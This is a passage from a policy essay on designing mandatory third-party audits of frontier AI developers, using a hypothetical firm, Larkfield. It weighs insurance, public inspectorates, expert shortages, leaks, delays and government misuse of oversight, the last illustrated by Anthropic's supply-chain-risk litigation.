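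Insurance deals with the conflict of interest better than letting Larkfield hire its own verifier, but it works poorly for the largest disasters. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected loss is $500 million a year. If the policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, 2 per cent of the total, so it has little reason to insist on expensive precautions. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money that they lose if a defined disaster happens. These could bring in more capital, but investors' losses would still be limited to what they had put up.

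Insurers also cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. An insurer would therefore need someone to audit Larkfield before it could set a sensible price. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG and other insurers have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Compulsory cover would usefully supplement assigned audits, mainly for harms costing up to a few billion dollars.

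The other alternative to private audits is a public inspectorate that employs all the inspectors. It would have no clients to please, and the law could give it powers that no private firm should hold. But it would struggle to match the industry's pay, and one hostile government could weaken the whole system. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the federal testing centre CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader by November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

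Combining the agency with the assigned firms would make oversight harder to disable. The agency would employ enough specialists to rerun tests and issue orders, while the firms did most of the daily work. If a government stripped the agency of staff, the firms would still have their legal access and levy income.

### Harms the design could miss

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

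Larkfield's audit would cover internal use, a source of risk that a check at release would miss. It would still miss dangers that arise only when many companies' models interact. It would also do little for people refused a job or a benefit because of a faulty AI system, who need an ombudsman and a right of appeal. A favorable audit report should not give Larkfield immunity from lawsuits, because that would protect the company and leave the public worse off.

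### Experts, secrets, delay and developers abroad

The shortage of experts is probably the hardest practical problem. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If each country required its own audits, the same few specialists would repeat the same work. Governments could accept one another's audits, at least for tests that a second team had rerun. Ordinary auditors could check the simpler facts, leaving the specialists to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

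Larkfield is reasonably worried about leaks. Thirty auditors are few compared with the thousands of employees it already trusts, but an auditor who has worked at three developers would be a valuable target for a spy. The most sensitive files should stay on Larkfield's premises. Given the failed KPMG prosecutions, the law should also make leaking them a specific crime.

On the earlier assumptions, each day of delay to a release costs Larkfield about $9 million, so a three-week audit that held up the release would cost about $200 million. The auditor should therefore start during training and finish within 15 working days of receiving the final version. If the auditor ran late, Larkfield could begin with 50 engineers in a sealed environment. The 15 days would exclude any time the auditor spent waiting for records from Larkfield, because otherwise Larkfield could use up the time by answering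 slowly.

A country's best leverage over foreign developers is access to its customers. China long refused to let the PCAOB inspect its audit firms. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 China gave the inspectors access. A country could similarly require any developer that sells advanced models there to accept its audits. This rule would have little effect on a foreign developer that gives its model files away and needs no local customers. Checks on chips and data centres might at least reveal that such a developer was training a large model.

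### When the state misuses oversight

A government that can halt Larkfield's model might use that power to punish the company or to get something else from it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how this could happen, though it was about military purchasing, not safety oversight. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and that the government rejected any restrictions.

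On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which calls the government's record justifying these actions "slim".

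The government's supporters argue that an army cannot depend on a supplier that reserves the right to decide how the army fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Anthropic says the government excluded it for disagreeing, and that this threatens every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

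The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief), and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in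 November.

The Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier. But the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic looks more like punishment, because it is hard to see how that protected military supplies. The rulings also suggest that Larkfield could not count on the courts, because judges may defer to officials who cite national security and an unpredictable technology.

The law should therefore keep safety oversight separate from government purchasing. The White House task force that agreed the AI accord's deadlines mixes the two, because the Director of National Intelligence chairs it, as Stan reports, and intelligence agencies might buy the same models. An order against Larkfield should rest on a recorded test result and lapse unless a second team confirms the result or the agency publishes its reasons for continuing it. Under the FRONTIER bill, federal officials could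 restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders. That clause would not have stopped the Pentagon, which relied on supply-chain law, so Larkfield would also need a ban on using audit findings against it in a contract dispute.
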